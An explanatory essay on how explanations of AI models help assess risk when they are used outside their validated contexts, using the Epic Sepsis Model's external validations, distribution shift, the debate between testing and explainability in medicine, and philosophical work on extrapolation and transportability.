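# How Explainability Supports Risk Assessment of AI Systems Used Outside Their Validated Contexts

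## Why past test results may not hold in a new setting

Explainability (or interpretability) is the degree to which people can work out what an AI system's output depends on, and how. It matters in risk assessment because organisations often use AI systems on people, data or tasks they weren't tested on. The assessor, who may be a developer, hospital, regulator or user, then has to judge the risk in a new setting with test results from a different one. An explanation might help, since an assessor who knows what a system relies on may be able to tell whether it will still work where those things are different. Some researchers doubt this and would rely on testing alone.

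### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and about one in three patients who die in US hospitals has it. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies record-keeping software to more than half of US hospitals, released a model to predict it. About every 15 minutes, the Epic Sepsis Model uses data from a patient's electronic record to compute a score from 0 to 100. Each hospital picks the score at which staff receive an alert. Epic built the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems from 2013 to 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

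Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles et al., 2021) found an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine, which had contributed no data to the model's development. With the alert set at a score of 6, the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%) and still raised alerts on 18% of all hospitalised patients. About one in eight alerts was correct. Early warning matters most for patients whose doctors have not given antibiotics in time, and the model identified only 183 such patients, 7% of all sepsis cases.

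Part of the gap comes from differences in how Epic and the University of Michigan team tested the model. Karandeep Singh, one of the study's authors, said in University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the federal health agencies and excluded scores from after the intervention. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* reports Epic's objections that the researchers had not calibrated the model to their own patients and had defined sepsis differently. Both objections are partly fair, and Singh did not think Epic's analysis was wrong. But neither objection makes 0.76 to 0.83 the right figure for a hospital that wants warning of sepsis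 its doctors have not yet noticed.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how the model's performance depended on when its scores were taken, using 77,582 hospitalisations at the same medical centre. The AUC was 0.87 when they counted every score up to discharge, but 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when they also excluded scores from after doctors had begun to act by ordering antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test. Scores from early in a stay are based on less data, which makes prediction harder. But the model also used antibiotics as an input, so it was partly detecting the doctors' own suspicion of sepsis.

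In 2022, Epic released a new version of its sepsis model, a gradient-boosted tree model, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. Hospitals can train it on their own patients. According to a spokesperson in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, Epic also changed its definition of sepsis to Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition that did not exist when it developed the first model. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 encounters at four US health systems and measured AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92 for the new model. The old model, run silently on the same patients, had AUCs from 0.65 to 0.84.

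The new version of Epic's sepsis model still varies a good deal from site to site. When Wong and colleagues set the alert at each site to catch 60% of sepsis cases, the threshold score was 14 at one site and 37 at another. Between 13% and 26% of the patients above that threshold had sepsis. Results also depend on how sepsis is defined. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested a copy trained at the Mass General Brigham hospitals and got an AUC of 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85, depending on which of three standard definitions they used. According to Epic, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

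### Validated context and distribution shift

A system's validated context is the population, data, task and way of use for which someone has measured its performance. This context is usually narrow. Mark Sendak and two colleagues at Duke University observe in *AI Transparency* (ACR Bulletin, 2021) that developers typically validate a medical AI tool for one decision point, in one population and setting, at one time. External validity is the extent to which a result from one setting holds in another, and an external validation measures it by running the system on data from a source its developers did not use. An AUC of 0.83, for example, depends on the patients, definitions and timing used in the test as well as on the model.

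Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was built or tested on and the data it meets in use. Write x for the inputs (vital signs, laboratory results and so on) and y for the outcome (sepsis or no sepsis). Statisticians separate three kinds of shift:

- The inputs change (covariate shift). P(x) is different, while a patient with a given record is as likely to have sepsis as before. Example: a hospital treats far more cancer patients than the hospitals that supplied the data.
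- The frequency of the outcome changes (prior or label shift). P(y) is different, while patients with sepsis look as they did before, and so do patients without it. Example: sepsis occurs in 7% of encounters at one hospital and 2% at another.
- The relation between input and outcome changes (concept shift). P(y | x), the probability of sepsis given the record, is different. Example: a hospital starts taking blood cultures from every patient with a fever, so a culture order no longer means that a doctor suspects sepsis.

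A change in how common a condition is can by itself change how often a model's alerts are correct. If a model catches 60% of sepsis cases and wrongly flags 4% of other patients, the proportion of its alerts that are correct is 0.60p / (0.60p + 0.04(1 − p)), where p is the share of patients with sepsis. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, one of the four health systems in the 2026 study, p was 2.2%, so 25% of the model's alerts would be correct. At Oregon Health & Science University, p was 7.1%, so 53% would be correct.

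The observed figures were 20% and 26%, because the model wrongly flagged about 12% of patients without sepsis in Oregon and 4% in Cleveland. A difference in how common sepsis was would not have changed that rate, so something else differed as well. Each site had tuned its own copy of the model, but Wong and colleagues also point to differences in patients, since specialist referral centres see more complicated cases and more sepsis that begins in hospital, which is harder to predict. The first version of the model also did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions at once, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

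Some kinds of shift are easier for an assessor to anticipate than others. An assessor can detect a change in the inputs by comparing the records of two hospitals, before patient outcomes are known. Ordinary hospital statistics show how common the outcome is, and a statistician can correct the predicted probabilities for it. A change in the relation between input and outcome is harder to detect because the inputs may look the same as before. The assessor then has to wait for outcomes, or know enough about why the model uses an input to see that the reason no longer holds.

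### How systems leave their validated contexts

The most obvious reason past results may not hold is a move to another hospital or country, where staff may record, measure and treat things differently. A model can still perform well after such a move. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested Sepsis Watch, a model from Duke's own hospitals, in the emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system, and measured AUCs between 0.906 and 0.960 over 205,005 encounters. But *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that AUCs ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 across external tests of Epic's first sepsis model. A pooled analysis by researchers at Northwell Health found a mean AUC of 0.65 for the Epic Sepsis Model, according to TechTarget. Knowing only that a hospital is new is therefore little help in predicting how well a model will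 perform there.

Off-label use is a second way AI systems come to be used outside their validated contexts. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration approves medical devices for specific uses. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* (Baroudi, Brock and colleagues, 2023) defines off-label use as use in a way the agency has not approved, which can make the provider liable for harm. The term describes a product's legal status, which may not match the test evidence. A hospital can use a tool exactly as approved on patients unlike any in the approval studies, or use it off-label on patients for whom good tests exist.

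People also give a system new tasks, often without deciding to. The Duke team found that clinicians who had grown used to a tool for one purpose began to consider it for others, with little sense of how narrowly it had been tested. One user believed that the sepsis model searched doctors' notes for signs of sepsis, but its developers had trained it only on structured data such as vital signs and medications. The task also changes when clinicians use a score to catch sepsis early but its reported accuracy came partly from cases that doctors had already recognised.

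Finally, conditions can change around a system that stays in the same place. For *AI Gone Astray* (2022), the technical supplement to an investigation by the health news site STAT, researchers trained replicas of commercial sepsis models on a public set of hospital records and tracked their performance over time. The AUC of the Epic replica, a neural network that used the same inputs as Epic's model, fell from 0.729 to 0.525 over a decade. Only some of the models in the study declined. Dutta and colleagues found no drift in the new version of Epic's own model, but their study covered less than six months. A model's alerts can also cause drift by changing how often doctors order the tests and drugs that feed back into the data.

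External validation would catch many of these failures, but most developers have not done it. *Beyond the Black Box* (Singh, Dangi and Pokharel, 2026) reviewed AI in neurosurgery and found that fewer than 20% of studies included external validation. The largest review it drew on for diseases of the brain's blood vessels covered 60 studies, of which 10 reported external validation and 40 relied on patients from a single institution. Those figures cover one specialty, and commercial products may have undergone further tests that outsiders cannot see. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* quotes the 2021 Michigan study's complaint that vendors circulate confidential performance documents that have not been peer reviewed and may not match results in practice.

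### Risk when the error rate is unknown

Risk is the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity, added up across all possible harms. A sepsis model can do harm by missing a case, so that treatment starts late, or by raising false alarms, so that staff waste time and stop responding. Severity is often easier to estimate than probability. Dutta and colleagues, for example, cite studies that link each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% rise in mortality. The probability depends on the model's error rate, which changes from one setting to the next. Baroudi and colleagues describe radiotherapy groups that used failure modes and effects analysis before introducing automated tools. In that method, a team lists the ways a process can go wrong and rates each for likelihood and severity, so it needs some basis for estimating likelihood.

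A hospital can respond to a high error rate if it knows the rate. Once Michigan Medicine knew that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases at its chosen threshold, it could lower the threshold, rely on its own screening or switch the model off. A hospital that has not tested the model locally does not know whether its copy misses two-thirds of cases or one-fifth.

Suppose one hospital knows that its model misses 20% of cases, and another thinks its model is equally likely to miss 5% or 35%. Both should expect 200 misses in 1,000 cases. The first will see about that many, but the second will see either about 50 or about 350, and would benefit from finding out which before it commits to using the model. People who use a system outside its validated context usually know even less than the second hospital, because they have no good grounds for either rate or the even odds. An explanation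 helps them if it narrows the range of plausible miss rates or shows which end is more likely.

### Kinds of explanation

An explanation describes what a system's output depends on and how. Some models are inherently interpretable, meaning they are simple enough for people to read their workings directly. Epic's first model was a logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score, so anyone with the list of weights can see what raises the score. Few people could follow the many trees of the second version in the same way. For a model like that, an analyst can apply a separate method after training to produce a post hoc explanation. This explanation may not be faithful, meaning it may not match what the model actually computes. Explanations can be local, covering one output such as a patient's score, or global, covering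 the model as a whole. Feature attribution gives each part of the input a number for its contribution to the output, while mechanistic interpretability studies the internal parts and computations of a neural network.

Wong and colleagues list the use of antibiotics as a predictor among the likely reasons Epic's first model performed poorly elsewhere. Even a simple explanation of the model, such as a list of its weights, could have led an assessor to suspect, before any test, that the score would be less useful to a doctor who had not yet prescribed antibiotics. But the assessor could not have worked out from the weights alone that the AUC would fall to 0.47.

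## The dispute over whether testing is enough

A hospital that has measured how many sepsis cases a model misses among its own patients can act on that number without knowing anything about the model's weights. Some doctors and philosophers conclude that good testing is all anyone needs before using an AI system. Others think a doctor should not act on an output that nobody can explain. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, defines the two positions as follows:

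- Validation View: if a black-box AI device has passed the standard tests of safety and reliability for medical drugs and devices, a clinician is justified in using its output to make decisions.
- Explanation View: a clinician is justified in using a black-box output only if she has a post hoc explanation that enables her to understand why the system produced it.

A black box here is a model so complex that people cannot work out why a given input leads to a given output.

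The two views conflict over a system that has passed its tests but comes with no explanation. Under the Validation View, testing is sufficient for justified use, while under the Explanation View, an explanation is necessary. Because testing isn't defined as necessary, nor an explanation as sufficient, neither definition settles whether to use a system in a setting where nobody has tested it. To decide that, an assessor has to look at the arguments behind the views.

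Those arguments have not led to agreement in medicine. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviewed 34 publications from 25 journals and found neither a consensus nor a trend over time. *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences* (Mattioli and Pelillo, 2026) still calls the debate open.

### The case for testing

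Blackman and Veerapen identify the philosopher Alex John London as the figurehead of the side that puts accuracy first. London argued in 2019 that medicine is still a long way from understanding the causes of disease. Doctors often cannot say why a treatment works, so they already base many decisions on observed results rather than theory. He also thinks that a rigorous test often deserves more trust than the theory behind the treatment. For example, surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less aggressive operations for breast cancer, on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false.

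Nigam Shah, a professor of medicine at Stanford, similarly compares AI models to drugs in Stanford HAI's *Should AI Models Be Explainable?* (2021). He says doctors routinely prescribe about 4,900 drugs without fully knowing how most of them work, because randomised controlled trials have shown a benefit. Shah thinks "judicious testing should be enough" for AI models too, at least where a doctor still makes the decision. He would have the law require a causal explanation when a system automatically denies someone a loan, bail or a job interview.

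Insisting on explanations can also harm patients if it leads hospitals to choose a less accurate system. London points out that a test that misses more disease or raises more false alarms can cause illness and deaths that a better test would have prevented.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, add that the available explanations are often poor. A heat map, for example, colours the parts of a scan that counted most towards the output but doesn't show what the model detected there, a problem that Holm discusses as the "interpretability gap". Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, point out that a doctor who sees a bright patch over a kidney cannot tell whether the model recognised the kidney or picked up something irrelevant in the same place. She is likely to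 assume that the model relied on what she would have noticed, so the map may make her more confident without giving her a new reason to be. A heat map may also misrepresent what the model computed, and Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, notes that some methods have failed basic checks.

Until better explanation methods exist, Ghassemi and colleagues recommend rigorous internal and external validation, and they warn against making explainability a condition of clinical use. They object to explaining single outputs to the doctor treating a patient. According to Cinà and colleagues, Ghassemi's group accepts that the same techniques can help people understand a model in general. An assessor deciding whether to move a sepsis model to a new hospital wants to know what it relies on across thousands of patients, so the objection to explaining single outputs does not apply. The explanations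 may still be unfaithful to the model, however, and a summary of many wrong explanations will probably be wrong too.

### The case for explanation

Holm argues for explanation mainly because patients take part in medical decisions. Evidence-based medicine asks doctors to combine the best evidence with their own expertise and the patient's values, so doctor and patient deliberate together on many decisions. Holm uses an example from the philosophers Bjerring and Busch, in which an opaque system ranks treatments for a patient with breast cancer and recommends removing both breasts. The doctor can tell the patient the system's accuracy and the likely side effects, but she cannot say why this treatment is more likely to succeed than a less drastic one. Holm thinks they need that reason to decide together. He limits the claim to shared decisions and accepts that validated accuracy may be enough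 for other decisions.

Blackman and Veerapen answer that patients can give informed consent without knowing mechanisms, since doctors regularly treat conditions whose cause they do not know. They cite an estimate that up to two in three patients have a symptom that doctors never explain in biomedical terms. They also argue that a doctor with other knowledge to guide treatment can use the unexplained output as one piece of evidence among several, while a doctor without such knowledge cannot judge whether an explanation is any good and has to rely on the test results anyway.

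The dilemma leaves out a common case. A doctor who could not have ranked the treatments herself may still notice that the system relied on a biopsy result from the wrong patient. But the argument from shared decisions is mainly about what doctors owe their patients and does not help an assessor estimate how often the system will be wrong in a new hospital.

Explanations bear more directly on risk when developers use them to decide what to test. Cinà and colleagues argue that developers need not choose between trials and explanations, and that thorough evaluation should be the default. But trials are slow and expensive, and many trials of new drugs fail, so Cinà and colleagues are wary of starting many trials of tools whose workings nobody knows. With an explanation, developers can discard a clinically implausible model before it reaches a trial.

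It is unclear how often developers do this. Cinà, Röber and colleagues claimed in *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare* (2022), an earlier version of the same article, that explainability techniques lead developers to discard the vast majority of models before the test phase. In 2025 they wrote only that developers may discard models this way. They gave no figure in either version.

A model can also look implausible and still be right. Shah describes one that predicted deaths in hospital partly from whether a priest had visited the patient. Because the visit does not cause the death, a doctor who saw it on a list of factors might ignore an accurate warning that it was time to call the family. In Shah's view, the explanation makes a good model less useful. The same explanation might help an assessor at another hospital. If a chaplain there visits every patient on admission, a visit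 is no longer a sign that someone is dying, and the assessor can see the problem before anyone relies on the model.

*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, an article in the Hastings Center Report, argues that post hoc explanations can improve users' understanding of a system and the accuracy of doctors who work with it, even if they are only approximations, as critics charge. Holm cites an analogy with the ideal gas law, which simplifies the behaviour of real gases but still explains much about them.

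But chemists know that the ideal gas law becomes inaccurate at high pressures and low temperatures, while people who use a post hoc explanation rarely know its limits. An explanation fitted to a model's behaviour on one hospital's patients may not describe the model's behaviour on another's. Holm accepts that no explanations yet meet the standard of validated scientific models. According to Mattioli and Pelillo, the philosopher Florian Boge and Axel Mosig set a similar standard, that an explanation in medicine should be testable and tied to a hypothesis about causes.

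### Models that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that developers should build inherently interpretable models for high-stakes decisions rather than explain black boxes. In her view, a post hoc explanation must be wrong because it misrepresents how the model reaches its output. She also denies that interpretable models have to be less accurate. Blackman and Veerapen quote an account of her position which holds that many seemingly powerful models score well because they overfit, meaning they have learned quirks of the benchmark data. A model with a simpler form, or with medical knowledge built in, may perform more consistently across settings.

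Blackman and Veerapen reply with an argument from optimisation. Let A be the set of all possible models for a task, E the smaller set of interpretable ones, and R(f) the performance of a model f. Every member of E is also a member of A, so

max R(f) over E ≤ max R(f) over A.

The best interpretable model can equal the best model overall, but it cannot beat it.

The inequality is correct, but it compares the best possible models in a single setting. A developer chooses the model that does best on the available data, while a hospital elsewhere needs one that does well on different data. A black box that outperforms an interpretable model at one hospital may do worse than that model at another.

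Interpretable models can also fail in new settings. Epic's first sepsis model was easy to interpret but did badly in Michigan. The second version was less interpretable and did better, though local training may have helped it. Grote favours interpretable models but accepts that transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to work well on new data. Developers could in principle achieve this by training on larger and more varied datasets. But he adds that in medicine, privacy rules limit how much data hospitals can share, and there are usually too many misleading variables to remove them all.

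Grote doubts that very simple models are feasible for every medical task. He prefers to combine neural networks with interpretable parts, as in a network that reads mammograms by imitating how radiologists reason from earlier cases. The interpretable parts give an assessor a chance to spot a doubtful input, such as the antibiotics in Epic's first model.

### How far the comparison with drugs holds

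The case for the Validation View relies heavily on a comparison with drugs. Grote, quoted by Blackman and Veerapen, objects that drug trial results are often thought to hold for patients outside the trial, whereas a model's performance can fall sharply even at another hospital in the same city. One model for detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, outperformed expert ophthalmologists during training, but at a hospital in Thailand it could not grade many of the images because of poor lighting.

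A drug acts on the body, which works in much the same way across a city, but a model works on records and images, which each hospital produces in its own way. Replacing a hospital's cameras wouldn't change the effect of the drugs it prescribes, but Grote lists different cameras and different ways of labelling data among the changes that can make a model malfunction.

Models can do poorly in new settings even when their data is collected carefully. Researchers built models of schizophrenia symptoms using data from five multicentre trials of antipsychotic drugs. According to 2 Minute Medicine, models trained on one trial did poorly on the others, except between a few pairs of trials. All the patients had the same diagnosis, and the trials would have recorded their symptoms more systematically than most hospitals do.

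Defenders of the Validation View can answer that drug effects often fail to transfer too. Cinà and colleagues, who oppose this view, cite a large literature showing that many trials have unrepresentative patients, do not reflect clinical practice or soon go out of date. If doctors accept drugs on such evidence, it seems unfair to reject a model because its test results may not hold everywhere.

But doctors have some idea of when a drug's trial results will not apply. Blackman and Veerapen quote B. Chan's argument about lithium, which doctors use to stabilise mood without knowing exactly how it works. A doctor knows which factors she considered when prescribing it, and would hold back if hardly anyone of the patient's age or ethnicity had taken part in the trials. With a black-box AI system, she does not know which factors affected the output. Partial knowledge of a drug helps in the same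 way. Doctors know that the kidneys remove lithium from the body, so they are careful with patients whose kidneys work badly, even though this does not tell them why lithium affects mood.

Blackman and Veerapen reply that a doctor can compare her patient with the people in a model's training data just as she would with the people in a drug trial. If a model works badly on new patients, they blame the algorithm and its data, and argue that open documentation of how the model was developed would reveal the fault without an explanation of the output. A model with a sensible-looking explanation can also still be wrong.

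Their reply works well for age, sex, ethnicity and anything else developers thought to record, but less well for the lighting in a Thai hospital or a policy on blood cultures. Two hospitals differ in hundreds of ways, most of which make no difference to a given model, and documentation alone may not show which ones do. An assessor who knows that the model relies on culture orders knows to check when each hospital orders cultures. Philosophers who study extrapolation, the use of results from one setting to draw conclusions about another, give knowledge of mechanisms a similar role.

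Cinà and colleagues think a radiography machine is a better comparison than a drug. Only specialists may operate the machine, and they have to know something about how it works because it can fail in ways they need to control.

The case for testing is in one respect stronger for AI models than for drugs. A hospital can often run a model on last year's records and compare the outputs with what happened, but it cannot find out what a new drug would have done for last year's patients. It can also run a model silently on current patients, as researchers did with the old version of Epic's model. Doctors don't see the output, so the model's mistakes do not affect care. A silent test measures the model's accuracy, but finding out whether patients do better when doctors see its output takes a trial.

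### Uses that no test covers

In a well-known case, a model rated patients with pneumonia as less likely to die if they also had asthma. Doctors had been treating these patients aggressively in intensive care, which lowered their death rate. Supporters of explanation cite the case as a dangerous error that people can catch if they can see how a model works. London replies, in a passage that Blackman and Veerapen include, that the model was not biased if its task was to predict deaths under standard care. It would be misleading only for a different task, such as deciding who most needs intensive care. He also warns that people who understand a model's associations may be tempted to use it for tasks it hasn't been validated for.

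London proposes limiting each system to the tasks for which someone has shown it to be accurate. The Validation View implies the same limit, because a test can justify only the uses it covers. Outside the validated context, anyone who holds this view has to ask for a new test or advise against using the system.

Asking for a new test is often reasonable. If a hospital wants to estimate the share of sepsis cases that a model catches to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, and the true share is about 80%, it needs about 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05² ≈ 246 sepsis cases. At MetroHealth, where 2.2% of encounters involved sepsis, collecting that many cases would take about 11,200 encounters. For a condition that affects one patient in 10,000, it would take about 2.5 million encounters, more than any single hospital could collect in a reasonable time.

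Testing can be impractical for other reasons too. Testing a model that predicts the risk of a heart attack over ten years requires ten years of follow-up, unless the hospital has suitable old records. If a system acts without waiting for a doctor, a silent test cannot show everything that would happen in use, because the system's actions would change the patient's condition and therefore the system's later inputs. A live test would show these effects, but it would expose patients to the errors that the hospital is trying to measure.

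Refusing to use the system is not always the safe choice in these cases, because patients then depend on the hospital's existing practice, which may be less accurate. London's warning about inferior tests applies to that practice too. The assessor has to decide on indirect evidence, which may include an explanation of what the system relies on. Such an explanation is usually better at revealing a problem than at ruling one out. If it shows that the model depends on something the new hospital does differently, the assessor has a specific reason to expect errors, but a model whose inputs all look sensible may still fail for a reason nobody has thought of.

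## How knowing a mechanism supports a judgement about a new setting

People who assess AI systems have to apply results from one setting to another, as do doctors who prescribe a drug tested on other people and governments that copy another country's policy. Many philosophers who study such extrapolation think it helps to know the mechanism, meaning the parts and steps by which a cause produces its effect.

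### What an effect depends on

*Will This Policy Work for You?* (Cartwright, 2012) discusses a nutrition programme in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu that provided extra food and taught mothers how to feed their children better. Malnutrition fell, and World Bank evaluators credited half to three-quarters of the fall to this and other nutrition programmes in the area. The World Bank then funded a similar project in Bangladesh. After six years malnutrition was as common in the project areas as elsewhere, according to Save the Children, although carers there had learned more about nutrition.

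Families in Bangladesh often gave a child the project's food instead of the usual meal, and gave that meal to someone else. Men did the shopping in rural areas, and in many households the mother-in-law was in charge of the women, so many mothers could not act on what they had learned.

Cartwright describes the effect of a policy with the equation

Y = a + bX + W,

where Y is the outcome for one person, X is the policy, a is a starting level and W covers other causes. A randomised trial measures the average of b, multiplied by the change in X. It is tempting to treat b as a fixed property of the policy, but it stands for everything the policy needs in order to work, which Cartwright calls support factors. Suppose that teaching mothers helps only where they control their children's food. If 80% of mothers do so in one region and 30% in another, the average effect in the second region is only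 three-eighths as large, even though the lessons are the same.

Cartwright also points out that the same thing can play different roles in different places. The project's food supplemented children's diets in Tamil Nadu but often replaced other food in Bangladesh. Supplementary feeding may help children in both countries, but the project often did not provide it in Bangladesh. Hospital data can change its meaning in the same way. A sepsis model receives the same entry for a blood culture whether a doctor ordered it because they suspected an infection or the hospital orders one for every fever.

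A trial shows that a policy worked where it was tested. Cartwright argues that concluding it will work in a new setting also requires evidence that the same causal principle applies there, that the support factors are present, that local conditions are instances of the causes in the principle, and that every link between cause and effect holds. This evidence comes from theory and local knowledge. For example, the evaluator Howard White learned about the role of mothers-in-law from anthropological studies.

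### The extrapolator's circle

To justify applying a study's result to a new population, a researcher must know that the population is similar in the ways that matter. It is hard to learn this without also learning how the cause acts there, which would make the original study unnecessary. Daniel Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle in *Across the Boundaries* (2008).

Steel's solution is comparative process tracing, which Trott explains in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Steel's book. The researcher first works out the mechanism step by step in the population she can study. She then compares that population with the target population only at the stages where a difference is likely and would change the outcome. If any earlier difference would have to show up at a later stage, she can check the later stage alone.

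Steel's main example concerns aflatoxins, poisons from moulds that grow on food. They cause cancer in rats but apparently not in mice, and it would be unethical to give them to people in a trial. Researchers therefore compared how rats, mice and humans metabolise the poisons. The first phase was similar in all three species, but in the second, mice detoxified the poisons very effectively while rats and humans did not. The poisons also caused a distinctive mutation both in living rats and in human cells in the laboratory. Steel concludes that rats are a better guide to humans than mice are.

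Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013) argue in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation* that Steel has not escaped the circle, because his comparison uses studies of human metabolism and human cells that make the rat study redundant. That seems too strong. The human studies showed that some steps towards cancer were the same in rats and people, but not that the poison gives people tumours. The rat study supplied evidence about the remaining steps.

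Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, argues that comparative process tracing is of little use for predicting the effect of a new policy if researchers have only statistical data from the target population, and suggests that they also consider qualitative evidence. In the aflatoxin case, people had already eaten aflatoxins and some already had liver cancer, so researchers only had to decide whether the aflatoxins had caused the cancer, whereas a government considering a new policy has to predict its effect before the policy exists.

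### Objections from medicine

Howick and colleagues have three further objections to relying on mechanisms. One is that people often know only part of a mechanism. Doctors used to give heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed extra heartbeats, because they believed these heartbeats could lead to sudden death. A trial randomly assigned 1,827 patients to one of these drugs or a placebo. Within ten months, 4.5% of the patients taking either of two of the drugs had died of an irregular heartbeat or cardiac arrest, compared with 1.2% of those on placebo. The drugs had set off another mechanism that nobody suspected.

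Knowledge of a mechanism may also fail to carry over from the laboratory to patients. In laboratory studies, the herbal remedy St John's wort increased the activity of enzymes that break down about half of known drugs, including many steroids. But a clinical study suggested it did not lower levels of one group of steroids. Finally, mechanisms can behave irregularly. For example, epilepsy drugs sometimes cause seizures.

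Still, Howick and colleagues accept that a well-understood mechanism can help, often by giving a reason for caution. The arthritis drug benoxaprofen worked in trials on people aged 18 to 65 but killed a number of elderly patients when doctors began to prescribe it. The liver breaks the drug down, and frail elderly people have reduced liver function, so doctors could have foreseen the danger. Where nobody understands the mechanism well enough, Howick and colleagues suggest introducing a treatment slowly and adjusting it based on the results.

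### What changes when an AI system moves

Biologists who study rats to learn about humans have to allow for differences between their bodies, but two hospitals can run the same neural network with the same weights (the numbers fixed during training). If each hospital retrains the system, as hospitals can with Epic's second sepsis model, the copies will differ, and an explanation of one may not apply to another. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) argues that mechanistic interpretability has no coherent theory of when a claim about one language model's mechanisms will hold for a different model.

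A network may work differently in a new setting even if its weights stay the same. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2024) describes a network's mechanism in terms of its parts, such as neurons, layers and circuits (groups of neurons that work together), and the calculations they perform. What these parts do depends on the input. Many networks contain units that output zero unless the sum of the signals they receive exceeds a threshold. A unit that stayed at zero for every patient in the original tests might become active at a new hospital, and an explanation based on the original patients would have left it out.

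The relation between the inputs and the outcome can also change, and this relation lies outside the network. The network's mechanism turns a patient's record into a score, while a separate mechanism, made up of diseases, doctors' decisions and hospital routines, connects the record with what happens to the patient. An assessor who studies the network may learn that an order for a blood culture raises the score, but not why patients with such orders often have sepsis or whether they do at another hospital.

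The philosopher Emily Sullivan uses the term "link uncertainty" for a lack of evidence connecting a model to what it is meant to represent. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, she argues that link uncertainty limits what people can understand through a model more than the model's complexity does. An assessor who could follow every calculation in a sepsis model would still need to know about medicine and the hospital.

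An explanation of the network alone can sometimes make a failure predictable. *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Kästner and Crook, describes how CLIP, a model trained to match images with text from the internet, classified an apple as a phone when researchers stuck a label reading "phone" on it. Kästner and Crook say that ordinary reliability testing could not have revealed this in advance. Researchers who studied the network found neurons that responded both to images of a thing and to written words for it, and this finding made the mistake easy to explain and to predict in other images. But this is one case, recounted after the failure was known, so it does not show how often people could foresee such failures.

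The medical objections apply to neural networks to different degrees. Developers can inspect every weight in a network, whereas doctors could not inspect every process in the heart. But developers may still not understand what the weights do together, so they can make the same mistake as the doctors who prescribed the heart drugs. A network is usually more regular than a body, because the same input gives the same output unless the software adds randomness, but a small change to the input can change the output a great deal.

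The extrapolator's circle also applies to explanations of a model. An assessor must know something about a new hospital to tell whether an explanation is relevant there, but if she knew the outcomes of enough of its patients, she could measure the error rate directly and would not need the explanation. Explanations are most useful when she can learn something about the hospital without measuring the error rate. She can run the model on the hospital's records before the outcomes are known and see which inputs and parts of the network affect the scores. She can also ask its doctors about their routines, which takes far less time than a local test.

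### Recalculating an error rate

An assessor can sometimes use old test results to calculate an error rate for a new population. She divides the patients into groups, finds the error rate for each group in the original test, and weights these rates by each group's share of the new population:

new error rate = sum over groups z of (error rate in z) × (new share of z).

Suppose a model makes errors on 5% of younger patients and 20% of older ones. At the original hospital, 20% of patients are older, so the overall error rate is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 20% = 8%. At a new hospital where 60% are older, the overall rate would be 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 20% = 14%.

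This calculation adapts a formula from Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim's work on transportability, which asks when researchers can use an effect measured in one population to calculate the effect in another. In their notation,

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P\*(z).

Here do(x) means that someone sets x, for example by giving a treatment, and the asterisk marks the new population. The formula is valid if z captures every difference between the populations that affects the outcome once x is set. Khosrowi describes a similar method that the economists Hotz, Imbens and Mortimer proposed in 2005.

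The method corrects for a different mix of groups, but only if the rate within each group stays the same. Khosrowi gives the example of extra teaching, which might help pupils in one school system but harm them in another, where classmates look down on anyone who needs it. Knowing how many pupils receive it would not be enough to predict its effect. Similarly, if the model's error rate among older patients at the new hospital were 30% instead of 20%, the overall rate would be 20%, not 14%.

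To judge whether the model's error rate for older patients will be similar at a new hospital, an assessor needs to know why the model does worse on them. The model may rely on fever, which older patients with infections often do not have. That is due to ageing, so it will probably be true at the new hospital too. Alternatively, most older patients at the first hospital may have come from nursing homes that sent incomplete records. The error rate could then be much lower where nursing homes keep better records, and the assessor should group patients by the completeness of their records instead of their age.

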